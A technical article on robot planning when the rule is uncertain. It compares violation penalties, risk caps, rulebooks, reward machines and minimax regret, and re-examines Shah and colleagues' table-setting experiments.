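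Maximizing expected satisfaction is close to setting L to 1. When L = 1, a delivery that breaks the true rule is worth nothing, the same as no delivery. The two approaches differ only on runs that break a rule and also fail to deliver, which expected satisfaction does not penalize further. The reward machine of Shah and colleagues, which scores violated formulas as −1 and unsettled ones as 0, comes closer to L = 2, because a delivery that breaks the true rule scores 2 less than one that follows it. Under belief B, the ranking of plans a and b reverses at almost exactly L = 2, and the machine's average rewards for them are 0.76 and 0.752.

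The other criteria do not use a penalty, but their choices imply one:

| Criterion | Belief A | Belief B | Values of L that fit both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | a | a | below 0.476 |
| Expected satisfaction | b | a | 0.476 to 2.0 |
| Minimax regret (single plan), maximum coverage | b | b | 2.0 to 6.25 |
| Strict credible set, δ = 0.05 | c | b | 6.25 to 20.8 |
| Worst-case satisfaction | c | c | above 20.8 |

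A designer who finds a broken rule about three times as bad as a missed delivery would therefore choose the same plans as minimax regret in both cases, but not under all beliefs. If φ1 has a probability of 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each, minimax regret still selects plan b, which is now justified only if the penalty is above 13. Worst-case satisfaction still selects plan c, which requires a penalty above 62. The penalty needed to justify these choices rises as the prohibitions become less likely.

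A designer can also set a separate penalty for each prohibition. Suppose the penalty for breaking the check-in rule is 1. Under belief A, plan b is better than plan a if the penalty for entering a forbidden corridor is more than 0.45. The robot would therefore take the corridor if the ban might protect a freshly mopped floor (a penalty of 0.1), but not if it might protect an operating theatre (a penalty of 10). The probabilities of the formulas are the same in both cases.

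### Capping the chance of a violation

The size of a penalty does not by itself determine how often the robot will break a rule. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes tests of a path planner with failure penalties of 1, 10 and 100. The same penalty led to very different failure probabilities, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 1, the planner chose some paths that went straight through the obstacle, making failure certain, while heavy penalties often made it too cautious. In the delivery example with L = 1, the robot breaks the true prohibition with probability 0.08 under belief A and 0.0985 under belief B. The probability is higher under belief B because the robot is surer that nothing is prohibited and therefore takes the corridor.

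The alternative is to maximize D(π) subject to R(π) ≤ κ, where κ is the highest acceptable chance of a violation. With κ = 0.1, plan a meets the cap under belief B. Under belief A, plan b meets it with 0.02 to spare, and the robot can use up the remainder by following plan a in about 6% of runs:

(0.1 − 0.08) / (0.395 − 0.08) ≈ 0.063.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) showed in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that a plan may need such random choices, as well as memory of the run so far, to satisfy several temporal properties with given probabilities. No penalty makes the 6% mixture the only best choice. At L = 0.476, the robot is indifferent between a, b and every mixture of them, and at any other value it prefers a single plan. The mixture gains only about one delivery per 100 runs. Ayton and Williams (2018) compute deterministic plans instead in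 *Vulcan*, partly because mission planners can interpret and repeat them more easily.

In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) apply this approach to two co-safe temporal formulas, maximizing the probability of one while keeping the probability of the other above a floor τ. They point out that this differs from planning for the two formulas joined with "and", because the plan most likely to satisfy both may still miss the floor. In their test, a robot on a small grid had to visit A and then B, while the floor applied to visiting C, and absorbing barriers made the two aims conflict. Floors up to about 0.21 did not reduce the chance of completing the task. Higher floors did, and no plan could reach a floor above 0.64. *Verifiable Mission Planning For Space Operations* (2025) similarly maximizes a spacecraft's reward while requiring a temporal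 safety formula to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The δ in that requirement caps the probability of failure, but the δ that defines a credible set does not, even though *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) calls it the "maximum failure probability". For example, with δ = 0.05 and belief A, the paper's criterion selects plan b, which breaks the true prohibition with probability 0.08.

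When the rule itself is uncertain, a cap on the violation chance limits the average chance across the candidate rules, weighted by the belief. Plan a meets the cap under belief B. A hundred deliveries under this plan would most likely produce no violations, rather than about ten, but with probability 0.07 they would produce a hundred, because the corridor ban would apply on every run. A stricter designer could require a plan to meet the cap under each candidate rule separately. Of the four delivery plans, only plan c would pass.

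A fixed cap also doesn't account for how much the robot gains by taking a risk. If plan a delivered 81 parcels in 100 instead of 95, a robot with belief B and a cap of 0.1 would still choose it over plan b, roughly quadrupling its chance of a violation for one more delivery in 100. Ayton and Williams therefore let the cap rise with the expected reward, but more slowly as the reward grows. In their example, an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa should approach an obstacle for a very valuable sample but not for a slightly better one.

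### Ranking the rules

A designer who does not want to choose a penalty can rank the requirements instead. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) uses *rulebooks*, in which the preferred outcome may do worse on a lower rule only if it does better on a higher one. The delivery robot chooses plan c if it ranks the prohibition above delivery, and plan a if it ranks delivery first. Although plan b is best for a wide range of penalties, the robot never chooses it, because a strict ranking lets the smallest gain on the higher rule outweigh any loss on the lower one.

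*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) softens this with thresholds, giving each rule its own measure of risk and an acceptable level. The planner treats all risks below that level as equally good and compares the plans by the lower-ranked rules. With a threshold of 0.1 on the prohibition, the delivery robot chooses plan b under belief A and plan a under belief B, as it would with a cap and no mixing. When no plan meets the limit, Xuan and Wang's algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible, whereas the rulebook planner selects the plan that exceeds the threshold by the least.

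Rulebooks can also place different prohibitions at different levels. Suppose the robot ranks the corridor ban first, delivery second and the check-in rule third, with a threshold of 0.05 for each prohibition. Under belief A, it chooses plan b. If it instead ranks the check-in rule above delivery, it chooses plan c, because b breaks that rule with probability 0.08, which is above the threshold. Some rules may have equal rank, and others no order between them, as with the safety of property and the safety of animals in Wongpiromsarn's example. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), also by Wongpiromsarn, tests the approach on a simulated highway merge, with rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

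Wongpiromsarn, like Xuan and Wang, assumes that the planner knows the rules and is uncertain only about what will happen. The same calculations work for a belief over rules, but their results then also depend on whether the belief is right. Under belief B, raising the probability of φ2 from 0.07 to 0.075 and lowering that of φ1 by the same amount puts plan a above the threshold of 0.1. A robot that cannot mix plans would then switch to plan b, and its delivery rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.8.

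### Who sets the limit

The robot cannot derive L or κ from its belief. Demonstrations can make it more confident that a corridor is banned, but they don't show how much harm a violation would do. Xuan and Wang leave the required level to the user. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and the system's designer could add the risk measures. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve any manoeuvre that breaks a rule on purpose. Who decides matters because the person who benefits from a delivery is often not the person whom the rule protects. A recipient might set L low for a corridor that somebody else needs to keep clear.

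According to the 2014 work on bounded risk, a penalty is more useful to someone who cares mainly about how bad a failure would be, and a cap to someone who wants a firm limit on its probability. If the planner keeps D and R separate, a designer can inspect both and change either kind of limit later. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, found a similar advantage in simulations of damaged walking robots, though without temporal formulas. They capped the choice of routes the robot was unlikely to complete at 5% of all missions offered. On a four-legged robot, a planner that received only a learned preference among routes declined about 32% of missions, while planners that received predicted outcomes declined 7–8%. Training the preference with fixed penalties for bad routes nearly closed the gap, but the best penalty changed with the risk limit.

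### When doing nothing breaks a rule

Iqbal and Kumar also point out that a robot that declines every mission never exceeds the limit, so they count how many missions each planner keeps. The delivery robot could likewise meet a cap by refusing work. If it followed plan a in a quarter of runs and stayed put in the rest, its chance of a violation under belief A would be about 0.099. It would meet a cap of 0.1 but deliver only 24 parcels in 100 runs.

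A robot that stays put cannot violate any of the prohibitions here, because they all concern things it might do. Other safety rules require action. Xuan and Wang mention drones that must return to base for inspections, and in their grid test the "safety constraint" is to visit C, so a robot that never moves violates it.

A deadline has the same effect. The formula "deliver within an hour" is both safe and co-safe, since a delivery in time confirms it and an hour without one refutes it. An undelivered parcel is therefore both an unfinished task and a broken rule. Suppose the deadline applies with probability q, whichever of the three candidates is true, and every successful delivery meets it. Under belief A, the chance of breaking a rule becomes q for staying put, 0.7q for plan c and 0.08 + 0.2q for plan b. Once q exceeds 0.16, plan b breaks a rule less often than plan c and also delivers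 more, so plan c is not the better plan at any penalty. At q = 0.3, the three chances are 0.3, 0.21 and 0.14. No plan meets a cap of 0.1, and a rulebook with that threshold for broken rules would select plan b.

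## Computing a policy for several formulas

The delivery robot has only four plans, so it can apply any criterion by working through a short table. Most robots choose a new action at every step, so they have far too many plans to list. For some criteria, a designer can convert the belief into a single reward and maximize it with an ordinary planner or learning algorithm. Other criteria require keeping the candidates' satisfaction probabilities separate and solving a linear program.

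### From a belief to a reward machine

Shah and colleagues use a single reward. Their method has five steps:

1. Progress every candidate formula in parallel after each step of the run.
2. Keep a tuple, the list of what remains of each formula, as the robot's memory.
3. Starting from the original formulas, enumerate only the tuples that some sequence of events can produce.
4. Treat a tuple as terminal when all its formulas are settled, and give it a reward according to the chosen criterion.
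5. Combine the resulting reward machine with the environment, so that each state of the planning problem is a tuple paired with a state of the world.

A formula is settled once it is true, it is false, or only prohibitions remain. Every candidate formula joins a safe part to a co-safe part, which guarantees that its automaton is deterministic and has end states where the formula is settled.

Recall the paper's example with the forbidden place T0. The loose formula, G ¬T0 ∧ F W2, has probability 0.7. The strict one, with probability 0.3, adds ¬W2 U W1. The strict formula can be in four states and the loose one in three, which makes 12 combinations. Only five of them can occur:

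| What has happened | Left of the strict formula | Left of the loose formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | all of it | all of it | none yet |
| W1 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 | none yet |
| W1, then W2 | G ¬T0 | G ¬T0 | 1.0 |
| W2 without W1 | false | G ¬T0 | 0.4 |
| T0 before W2 | false | false | −1.0 |

For example, the strict formula cannot be satisfied while the loose one is false, because the strict formula implies the loose one. The strict formula also cannot be false while the loose one still requires a visit to W2, because only T0 or an early visit to W2 can break the strict formula. T0 also breaks the loose formula, and a visit to W2 completes it.

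The delivery example has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, of which eight can occur. They differ in whether the robot has entered the corridor, whether it has checked in first, and whether it has delivered. The four combinations with a delivery are terminal. Under belief A, the reward for a delivery is 0.2 if the robot used the corridor without checking in, 0.4 if it used the corridor and checked in, 0.8 if it did neither, and 1.0 if it checked in and did not use the corridor.

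The tuple matters because the same action can earn different rewards depending on what happened before. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for reaching an office only if it has already picked up coffee, which cannot be determined from its position alone. Adding the reward machine's state to the robot's state makes the reward depend only on the present, so standard algorithms apply.

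### How the number of states grows

For the dinner-table experiment, Shah and colleagues also report machine sizes for the credible sets, which fall between those for the most likely formula and the full belief. The last column multiplies each size by the table's 256 states:

| Formulas included | Machine states | Combined with the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely) | 193 | 49,408 |
| 3 (credible set, δ = 0.3) | 353 | 90,368 |
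| 4 (credible set, δ = 0.1) | 449 | 114,944 |
| 25 (all) | 3,025 | 774,400 |

In the worst case, the number of tuples grows exponentially with the number of formulas. If each of 25 candidate formulas required visiting a different place, the robot would have to track which places it had visited, and there would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of visited places.

The dinner-table machine is much smaller because its formulas overlap. Suppose all the candidate formulas require the same eight objects and differ only in their ordering constraints. Once a tuple records which objects are in place, adding a formula requires recording only whether the robot has already broken it.

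With eight objects and one rule that the first must come before the second, there are three permitted combinations of those two objects and 2⁶ combinations of the other six. Adding one state for a violation gives 3 × 2⁶ + 1 = 193 states, the size of the machine for the most likely formula. Stricter formulas can have smaller machines. If three of the eight objects must be placed in a fixed order, there are 4 × 2⁵ + 1 = 129 states.

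The combined figures also overstate the problem, because many of the pairs cannot occur. For example, the table is never empty in a machine state where only the fork is missing. In the case with one ordering rule, if objects stay where the robot puts them and a violation ends the run, each table state occurs with exactly one machine state, so only 256 of the 49,408 pairs can occur. A planner that enumerated reachable pairs, as the compilation does with tuples, could skip the rest.

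### Training every memory state from one step

If the robot doesn't know how its actions affect the world, it can learn a policy by trial and error. Shah and colleagues use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Ordinary Q-learning corrects only the estimate for the state the robot was in. With a reward machine, the robot can also work out what result the same step would have had if its memory had been different. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these results *counterfactual experiences*.

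Suppose the delivery robot avoids the corridor, does not check in, and hands over the parcel. Under belief A, it earns 0.8. The same handover would have earned 0.2 after a trip through the corridor, 1.0 after a check-in alone, and 0.4 after both. One handover therefore supplies four updates. This is valid because the robot's memory affects the reward but not the movement of the parcel, and the machine determines exactly which tuple would have come next. If checking in also unlocked a door, the lock would have to be part of the environment's state.

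Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the dinner-table task, Shah and colleagues trained one agent with counterfactual updates and one without, repeating the evaluation ten times for each. The agent with the updates learned faster, and its performance varied less between training runs. But the updates require more computation. With 3,025 tuples, each observed step produces 3,025 updates, some for pairs that cannot occur. The extra computation is worthwhile if moving a robot takes longer than updating a table.

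*Reward Machines* describes two other methods that help when the robot gets no reward until the end of a run. One adds small rewards for progress through the reward machine, chosen to leave the optimal policies unchanged. The other learns a separate skill for each transition in the reward machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. The second method can learn quickly but may settle on a worse policy. In the coffee task, the skill for fetching coffee takes the robot to the nearest coffee machine, even if going to another one would make the whole trip shorter.

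### Where the reward departs from the criterion

In the earlier discounting example, a factor of 0.95 made the delivery robot choose the corridor over the more reliable detour. With any factor above about 0.954, it would have chosen the detour. If every run is sure to end, a designer can avoid this distortion by not discounting.

Another departure is that the machine scores a formula as satisfied if only its safe part, such as a prohibition, remains when the last formula is settled. It therefore counts a violation of a prohibition only while another formula is open. When the delivery robot arrives by the detour without checking in, G ¬corridor is all that remains of φ2, so the run ends with a reward of 0.8. If the robot then drives home through the corridor, it breaks φ2, and the correct reward would have been 0.2. The designer can keep the rule open until the robot has parked by replacing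 G ¬corridor with ¬corridor U parked, where parking ends the run.

The compilation also assumes that the robot can tell which basic statements are true. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives the robot a belief over the machine's states. Its example is a mining robot that can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. Suppose the robot digs five times in a cell that it thinks has a 0.6 chance of containing gold. If it treats the five guesses as independent, when they actually repeat the same error, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99, even if the cell contains only pyrite. The paper's more robust method estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history. A robot that is uncertain about both the rule and the basic statements would need such an estimate alongside its belief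 about the rule.

### A linear program over expected visits

*Multi-objective model checking* treats each candidate's satisfaction probability as a separate quantity, so it can express a requirement such as "satisfy every candidate with probability at least 0.3", which a single reward cannot. Etessami and colleagues reduce the problem to a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums.

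Start with the combined states of environment and memory. For each non-terminal state x and action u, let y(x, u) be the expected number of times that the robot takes action u in state x. These numbers have to balance. The robot leaves a state as often as it starts there or arrives:

Σ over u of y(x, u) = start(x) + Σ over x′ and u′ of Pr(x | x′, u′) · y(x′, u′),

where start(x) is the probability of starting in x, and Pr(x | x′, u′) is the probability that action u′ leads from x′ to x. A run enters at most one terminal state, and only once, so the expected number of arrivals there is the probability of ending in that state. Adding up these probabilities over all terminal states where candidate i is satisfied gives s_i(π).

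The solution also specifies the plan. If the robot is expected to turn left at a junction 0.6 times and right 0.2 times, it should turn left with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 whenever it gets there. These expected counts could be infinite if the robot circled forever, so Etessami and colleagues first remove the states from which no target is reachable. They show that plans with finite expected counts are then enough.

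Several criteria now take one or two lines each:

- Minimax regret: minimize t, subject to v_i* − s_i(π) ≤ t for every candidate i.
- Worst-case satisfaction: maximize t, subject to s_i(π) ≥ t for every candidate i.
- A cap on violations: maximize D(π), subject to R(π) ≤ κ.

Minimax regret also requires the best achievable value for each candidate formula, which the planner finds beforehand by solving a separate problem for each one. The cap requires separate terminal states for runs that stop without a delivery, because those runs may have broken a rule too.

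The delivery example is small enough to treat the four plans as the only actions. The program for minimax regret then returns the same best mixture described earlier for that criterion, which uses plan a in about 6% of runs, plan b in 68% and plan d in 26%. This mixture has the same regret under all three candidate formulas, and lowering its regret under one would raise it under another.

### When a plan needs memory or a coin toss

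For a task that ends, a plan needs no memory beyond the tuple and the state of the environment, even when it has to satisfy several formulas with given probabilities. The plan may still have to choose actions at random in some states.

Endless tasks can require more memory. In an example adapted from Etessami and colleagues, a robot can either keep returning to region 1 or leave for region 2 for good. It should have some chance of visiting region 1 forever and some chance of visiting region 2 forever. A robot without memory that tossed a coin on every visit to region 1 would be certain to leave eventually. The robot instead has to toss the coin only on its first visit and remember not to toss it again.

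For a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, the planner can always find an optimal plan without random choices, as long as the plan can use the tuple. The criteria therefore divide as follows:

| Criterion | What the planner solves | May need random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | one reward, with a machine for one formula | no |
| Expected satisfaction, maximum coverage, weighted credible set | one reward, with a machine for all included formulas | no |
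| Strict credible set | one reward, paid only if the run satisfies the whole set | no |
| Fixed price L on violations | one reward, with deductions for broken prohibitions | no |
| Minimax regret | one problem per candidate, then a linear program | yes |
| Worst-case satisfaction, conditional value at risk | a linear program | yes |
| Cap on violations | a linear program | yes |

If the designer requires a deterministic plan for a criterion in the last three rows, the program needs yes-or-no variables for the robot's choices. It is then no longer an ordinary linear program and can be much harder to solve.

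### The Pareto curve

A designer who has not settled on a criterion may want to see all the compromises. The *Pareto curve* contains every achievable combination of values in which no value can improve without another getting worse. For delivery against violations under belief A, the curve runs from plan c through plan b to plan a, and the points between them are random mixtures of these plans. Its two straight edges have slopes of 6.25 and 0.476 deliveries per violation. A robot that gives each violation a fixed weight in deliveries switches plans at these same two values.

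Computing the entire curve exactly can take a long time. Etessami and colleagues construct problems with two objectives and n states in which the number of corners grows faster than any polynomial in n. They can approximate the curve in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, for any chosen ε. The approximation is a set of achievable points such that, for every achievable combination, some point in the set multiplied by 1 + ε matches or exceeds it. Minimax regret and the other criteria above need only one point, so they don't require computing the exact curve.

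The bound "polynomial in the size of the model" assumes that the formulas stay fixed. If they can grow, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in their length, which is no worse than for a single LTL formula. Using a linear program therefore does not remove the growth in memory states. With 25 unrelated errands, the program would still have to cover the same 34 million sets of visited places.

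Large linear programs are slow to solve in practice, even when the theory is favourable. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, instead approximate the Pareto curve using weighted sums of the objectives. They choose a weight for each objective and find the best plan for the weighted sum by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors. They then choose new weights where the approximation needs to improve. They report that their method ran up to 150 times faster than earlier methods based on linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. It also covers deadlines, which are impractical with linear programming.

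For candidate formulas, each set of weights acts like a belief, and each round involves maximizing expected satisfaction. The planner for a single reward can therefore be used within the planner for several. In the delivery example, weights of about 0.345, 0.065 and 0.59 on φ1, φ2 and φ3 give plans a, b and d the same weighted satisfaction, 0.327, while plan c reaches only 0.3. A planner that maximized expected satisfaction for those weights could return any of the three. Minimizing the maximum regret requires mixing them in particular proportions, which the weighted sum alone does not determine.

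### Finite lists and continuous sets

Minimax regret's reputation for being hard to compute comes largely from work on continuous sets of reward functions. Regan and Boutilier note in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that the problem is NP-hard, which Xu and Mannor proved in 2009. No known algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time.

For a fixed plan, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the set of possible reward functions, so a linear program with one constraint per corner is exact. The difficulty is the number of corners, which is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, if there are 50 unknown rewards, each between a lower and an upper bound. A list of 25 candidate formulas needs only 25 constraints. Adding every weighted average of the candidates' rewards would make the set continuous but add no corners, so the minimax-regret plan would stay the same.

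In their work on reward elicitation, Regan and Boutilier avoid listing all the corners by solving the program with a few constraints, finding the reward function for which the resulting plan has the most regret, adding a constraint for it and repeating. They usually needed few constraints, but each search for the worst reward function was slow because it involved a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Their later paper therefore prepares a limited set of plans in advance, each optimal for some possible reward function. In tests on small random problems, 500 plans reduced the error in the best achievable value to well under 1% of its starting level, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%.

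Planning step by step for the worst case does not solve the problem because, as Regan and Boutilier point out, it would let an imagined adversary choose a new reward function at every step. A delivery robot that planned this way would guard against the true formula changing during the run, although the human intends only one formula.

Minimax regret can be hard to optimize even with a finite list of possible worlds. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard when the same action can have different effects in different worlds. The proof starts from the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. It builds one world per clause, and the robot's action in each state sets one variable. Each world is easy on its own, because one suitable choice earns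 the reward, but a plan has zero regret in all of them only if its choices satisfy every clause. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds similar hardness when the transition probabilities are uncertain, even for very restricted kinds of uncertainty.

Candidate formulas avoid this problem because they share an environment. The robot moves through the building in the same way whichever formula is true, so one set of expected visits determines all the satisfaction probabilities. If a guard turned the robot back from the corridor only when the ban was real, the robot would move differently under φ1 and φ2. Each formula would then need its own set of expected visits, and requiring both sets to come from the same plan is not a linear constraint.

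## Experiments that compare the criteria

In work published in 2019 and 2020, Shah and colleagues compared four ways of acting on a belief: following the most likely formula, maximizing expected satisfaction, maximizing coverage, and adding up weighted scores over a credible set. They tested these in a small synthetic world, where the best behaviour is easy to work out by hand, and on a robot that sets a dinner table. In another 2020 study, people taught the robot themselves.

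### A world with four corners

The synthetic world has a starting point in the centre and four corners, labelled T0, W0, W1 and W2. The agent can move to any corner in one step. Every candidate formula forbids T0, and the other corners are possible targets. Shah and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents for the different criteria and recorded the agents' paths.

In one case the candidates are compatible. They require a visit to W0, W1 or W2, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. The agents behaved as follows:

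| Criterion | Corners always visited | Chance of missing the true target if the agent visits no others |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely formula | W0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted credible set, δ = 0.3 | W0, W2 | 0.25 |
| Expected satisfaction, maximum coverage | W0, W1, W2 | 0 |

The credible set leaves out W1 because the other two formulas already have a total probability of 0.75. The agents in the last row visited the three targets in every possible order. They had no reason to stop early, because the reward machine gives no reward until every formula is settled.

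The most-likely agent also sometimes passed through W1 or W2. Its policy was a *softmax*, which chooses actions at random but strongly favours those with higher estimated values. Going straight to W0 is worth 1, and stopping at another corner first is worth 0.95 because of discounting. At the temperature Shah and colleagues used, 0.02, a fully trained agent would choose the direct route about 12 times as often as either detour.

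In the other case the candidates conflict, because the formula with probability 0.8 requires a visit to W2 and the other two forbid it. The paper prints the latter two formulas identically, as G ¬T0 ∧ G ¬W2 ∧ F W1, although its text describes visits to "either 'W1' or 'W0'". The poster by Shah and Shah, which numbers the corners differently, shows that in the paper's labels the formula with probability 0.05 should require W1 and the one with probability 0.15 should require W0.

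The correction matters for maximum coverage because if the two formulas were the same, the criterion would count one rule twice, and merging the duplicates would leave a tie. With the corrected formulas, a run that visits W0 and W1 but not W2 satisfies two different candidates, and the coverage agent behaved this way. The expected-satisfaction agent always ended at W2. The path diagram in the workshop paper *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019) shows it also visiting W0 and W1 on the way. Those visits don't satisfy either unlikely formula once the agent reaches W2, so they only delay the reward.

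Shah and colleagues also consider nested formulas, where each one adds conditions to the last. If the loosest formula is the most likely, the most-likely agent ignores the extra conditions, while the coverage and expected-satisfaction agents follow them. An agent with a credible set follows them when δ is small and drops them as δ grows. The paper says this agent relaxes when its risk tolerance *decreases*, but by the paper's own definition a larger δ shrinks the credible set.

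These cases confirm that training produces the behaviour each criterion calls for. They don't measure how well the criteria work, because Shah and colleagues did not draw a true formula from the belief and count how often each agent satisfied it.

### Setting the dinner table

The true formula is known in the dinner-table study. The robot must place eight objects, three of which form a stack, so the dinner plate must go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The robot chooses which object to place next. In simulation, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed attempt only wastes time.

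Shah and colleagues computed the belief from 30 of 71 recorded human demonstrations. They had also computed beliefs from other numbers of demonstrations, and chose this one because it was the most uncertain. This makes the test favourable to hedging, because an agent whose belief is correct and nearly certain gains little from considering other formulas.

According to the paper, the true formula ranked fourth among the 25 in the belief, but Shah and Shah's poster places it third. The poster gives the top four probabilities as 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20. These fit the credible sets in the paper, since the top three formulas total 0.74, enough for δ = 0.3, and the top four total 0.94, enough for δ = 0.1. The agent with δ = 0.3 therefore planned without the true formula if it ranked fourth, but with it if it ranked third. In the second case, the agent's low error rate is no evidence that a robot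 can follow a rule missing from its list.

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning With Uncertain Specifications*, the first version of the paper, trained the table-setting robot only to maximize expected satisfaction. The comparison appeared in the 2020 journal version. For each criterion, Shah and colleagues ran the robot arm 20 times and simulated 20,000 more runs, with these results in simulation:

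| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke a true constraint | Share of runs | Distinct orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3 | 0.015% | 1,962 |
| Weighted credible set, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0.025% | 4,253 |
| Weighted credible set, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 0.065% | 4,882 |
| Most likely formula | 1 | 10,080 | 50.4% | 10,215 |

Maximum coverage is not in this comparison.

### One missing constraint

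The large gap arises because the most likely formula lacks one true ordering constraint. Suppose this formula requires the small plate to come before the bowl but leaves the dinner plate free, which is consistent with the size of its automaton. If the robot chooses at random among the permitted objects, the dinner plate and the small plate are equally likely to come first. The robot would then get the order wrong in half of its runs, or about 10,000 of 20,000, which matches the observed error rate.

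The 50.4% error rate shows that a formula missing only one condition can lead to failure in about half of the runs, but it is not a typical rate for agents that act on the most likely formula. The rate depends on which constraint is missing. If the top formula had required the dinner plate before the small plate and left the bowl unconstrained, the same random choice would have broken the true rule in three runs out of four. If the formula had contained a needless constraint instead of lacking a true one, the robot would never have broken the true rule.

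The 20 runs on the robot arm were enough to detect an error rate of one half, since the chance of seeing no violation in 20 runs at that rate is about one in a million. But 20 runs were too few to distinguish between the other three agents, because even the worst of them would break a constraint only about once in 1,500 runs.

### Three, five and thirteen violations

The small violation counts fall in the order one would expect if considering more formulas made the robot safer, but this is weak evidence. The difference between three and five violations could easily be chance. The difference between three and thirteen is harder to attribute to chance in the test runs, because two policies with the same error rate would split 16 violations at least that unevenly about 2% of the time.

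However, that calculation compares two trained policies rather than the criteria themselves. Q-learning starts from random exploration, so training the same agent again could produce a policy with a different error rate. Shah and colleagues do not state how many policies they trained for each criterion, but their wording suggests one. The evaluation they repeated ten times was for the learning curves, which compare two ways of training an expected-satisfaction agent. Running one policy twenty thousand times measures its error rate precisely but does not show how much the rate varies between training runs.

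Random action choice could also have caused the violations, because the robot followed a softmax policy, but it should almost never do so when the values are well learned. Breaking a rule that appears in a formula with probability 0.20 lowers the reward by 0.4, because the score for that formula falls from 1 to −1. At a temperature of 0.01, which Shah and colleagues used for the learning curves, the odds against such a choice are about e⁴⁰ to 1 before discounting. If they used the same temperature in the final tests, the few violations more likely came from states whose values the agent had not learned well.

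Shah's undated research statement, *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, gives an error rate of about 0.01% for robots that plan this way after 30 demonstrations. This figure matches the expected-satisfaction row of the table and, like that row, covers only one belief, one task and probably one trained policy.

### Variety of behaviour and risk

Shah and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between creativity, meaning the number of different ways the robot sets the table, and the risk of breaking a rule. Computation also matters, because the safest agent needs the largest reward machine. The most-likely agent has the greatest variety, with 10,215 orders, but at least 3,495 of them break the true formula, since only 6,720 orders satisfy it.

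For comparison, a robot that knows the true formula and chooses at random among the objects it may place at each step would produce about 5,360 different orders in 20,000 runs. The agents with credible sets come fairly close, producing 4,882 and 4,253. The expected-satisfaction agent produces 1,962, little more than a third of the random robot's total.

The agent with δ = 0.1 and the expected-satisfaction agent differ only in the 21 least likely formulas, which together have a probability of about 0.06. Adding these formulas cut the number of orders in which the robot set the table by 2,291, more than half, and reduced violations from five to three in 20,000 runs. Either difference could be due to training rather than the criteria.

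Formulas this unlikely can still have a strong effect. Suppose all 21 contain the same needless ordering rule. Breaking it lowers the reward by 0.12, so a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.01 would almost never break it. If only one contains the rule, breaking it lowers the reward by about 0.006, and the policy would follow the rule less than twice as often as it broke it. Poorly learned values could also reduce variety, because at this temperature even a small error makes one order look clearly better. Training several agents for each criterion would show which explanation is right.

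The robot arm produced 20 different orders in 20 runs under each of the three cautious criteria. This is weak evidence of how their variety compares, because even a robot that chose among only 1,962 equally likely orders would have about a nine in ten chance of not repeating an order in 20 runs.

### The criteria that the experiments left out

Shah and colleagues did not test minimax regret, worst-case satisfaction or the strict credible set. On the dinner-table belief, these criteria would probably have led to the same behaviour as expected satisfaction. In the 2019 version, Shah and colleagues write that the robot found executions that satisfied all the formulas in the belief. A robot can repeat failed placements, so it can complete a placement order that satisfies every formula with certainty. It then has no regret under any candidate, a worst-case satisfaction of 1 and the highest possible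 expected satisfaction.

The dinner-table experiment therefore tests how many formulas an agent should consider. It doesn't show what to do when the formulas conflict, as in the delivery example, where satisfying the check-in rule makes a successful delivery much less likely.

The conflicting case in the synthetic world is the published case closest to that problem, and the untested criteria would have behaved differently there. The agent can satisfy any one of the three formulas with certainty if it plans for that formula alone. Every fixed path fails at least one of them, so its largest regret is 1. If the agent may choose at random, the minimax-regret policy is to toss a fair coin between going to W2 and visiting W0 and W1 without W2. This lowers the largest regret to 0.5, but expected satisfaction is also 0.5, compared with 0.8 for always going to W2. A strict credible set with δ = 0.1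 would contain both the formula that requires W2 and one that forbids it, so no run could satisfy every formula in the set.

### Robots taught by 27 people

In their 2020 robot-training paper, Shah and colleagues had 27 participants teach a robot to set a table. Fifteen worked with the robot in person. After the pandemic stopped laboratory visits, the other twelve commanded it remotely and watched it by video. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three runs, which the robot had chosen so that it could learn from the judgments. The robot then set the table three times as a test.

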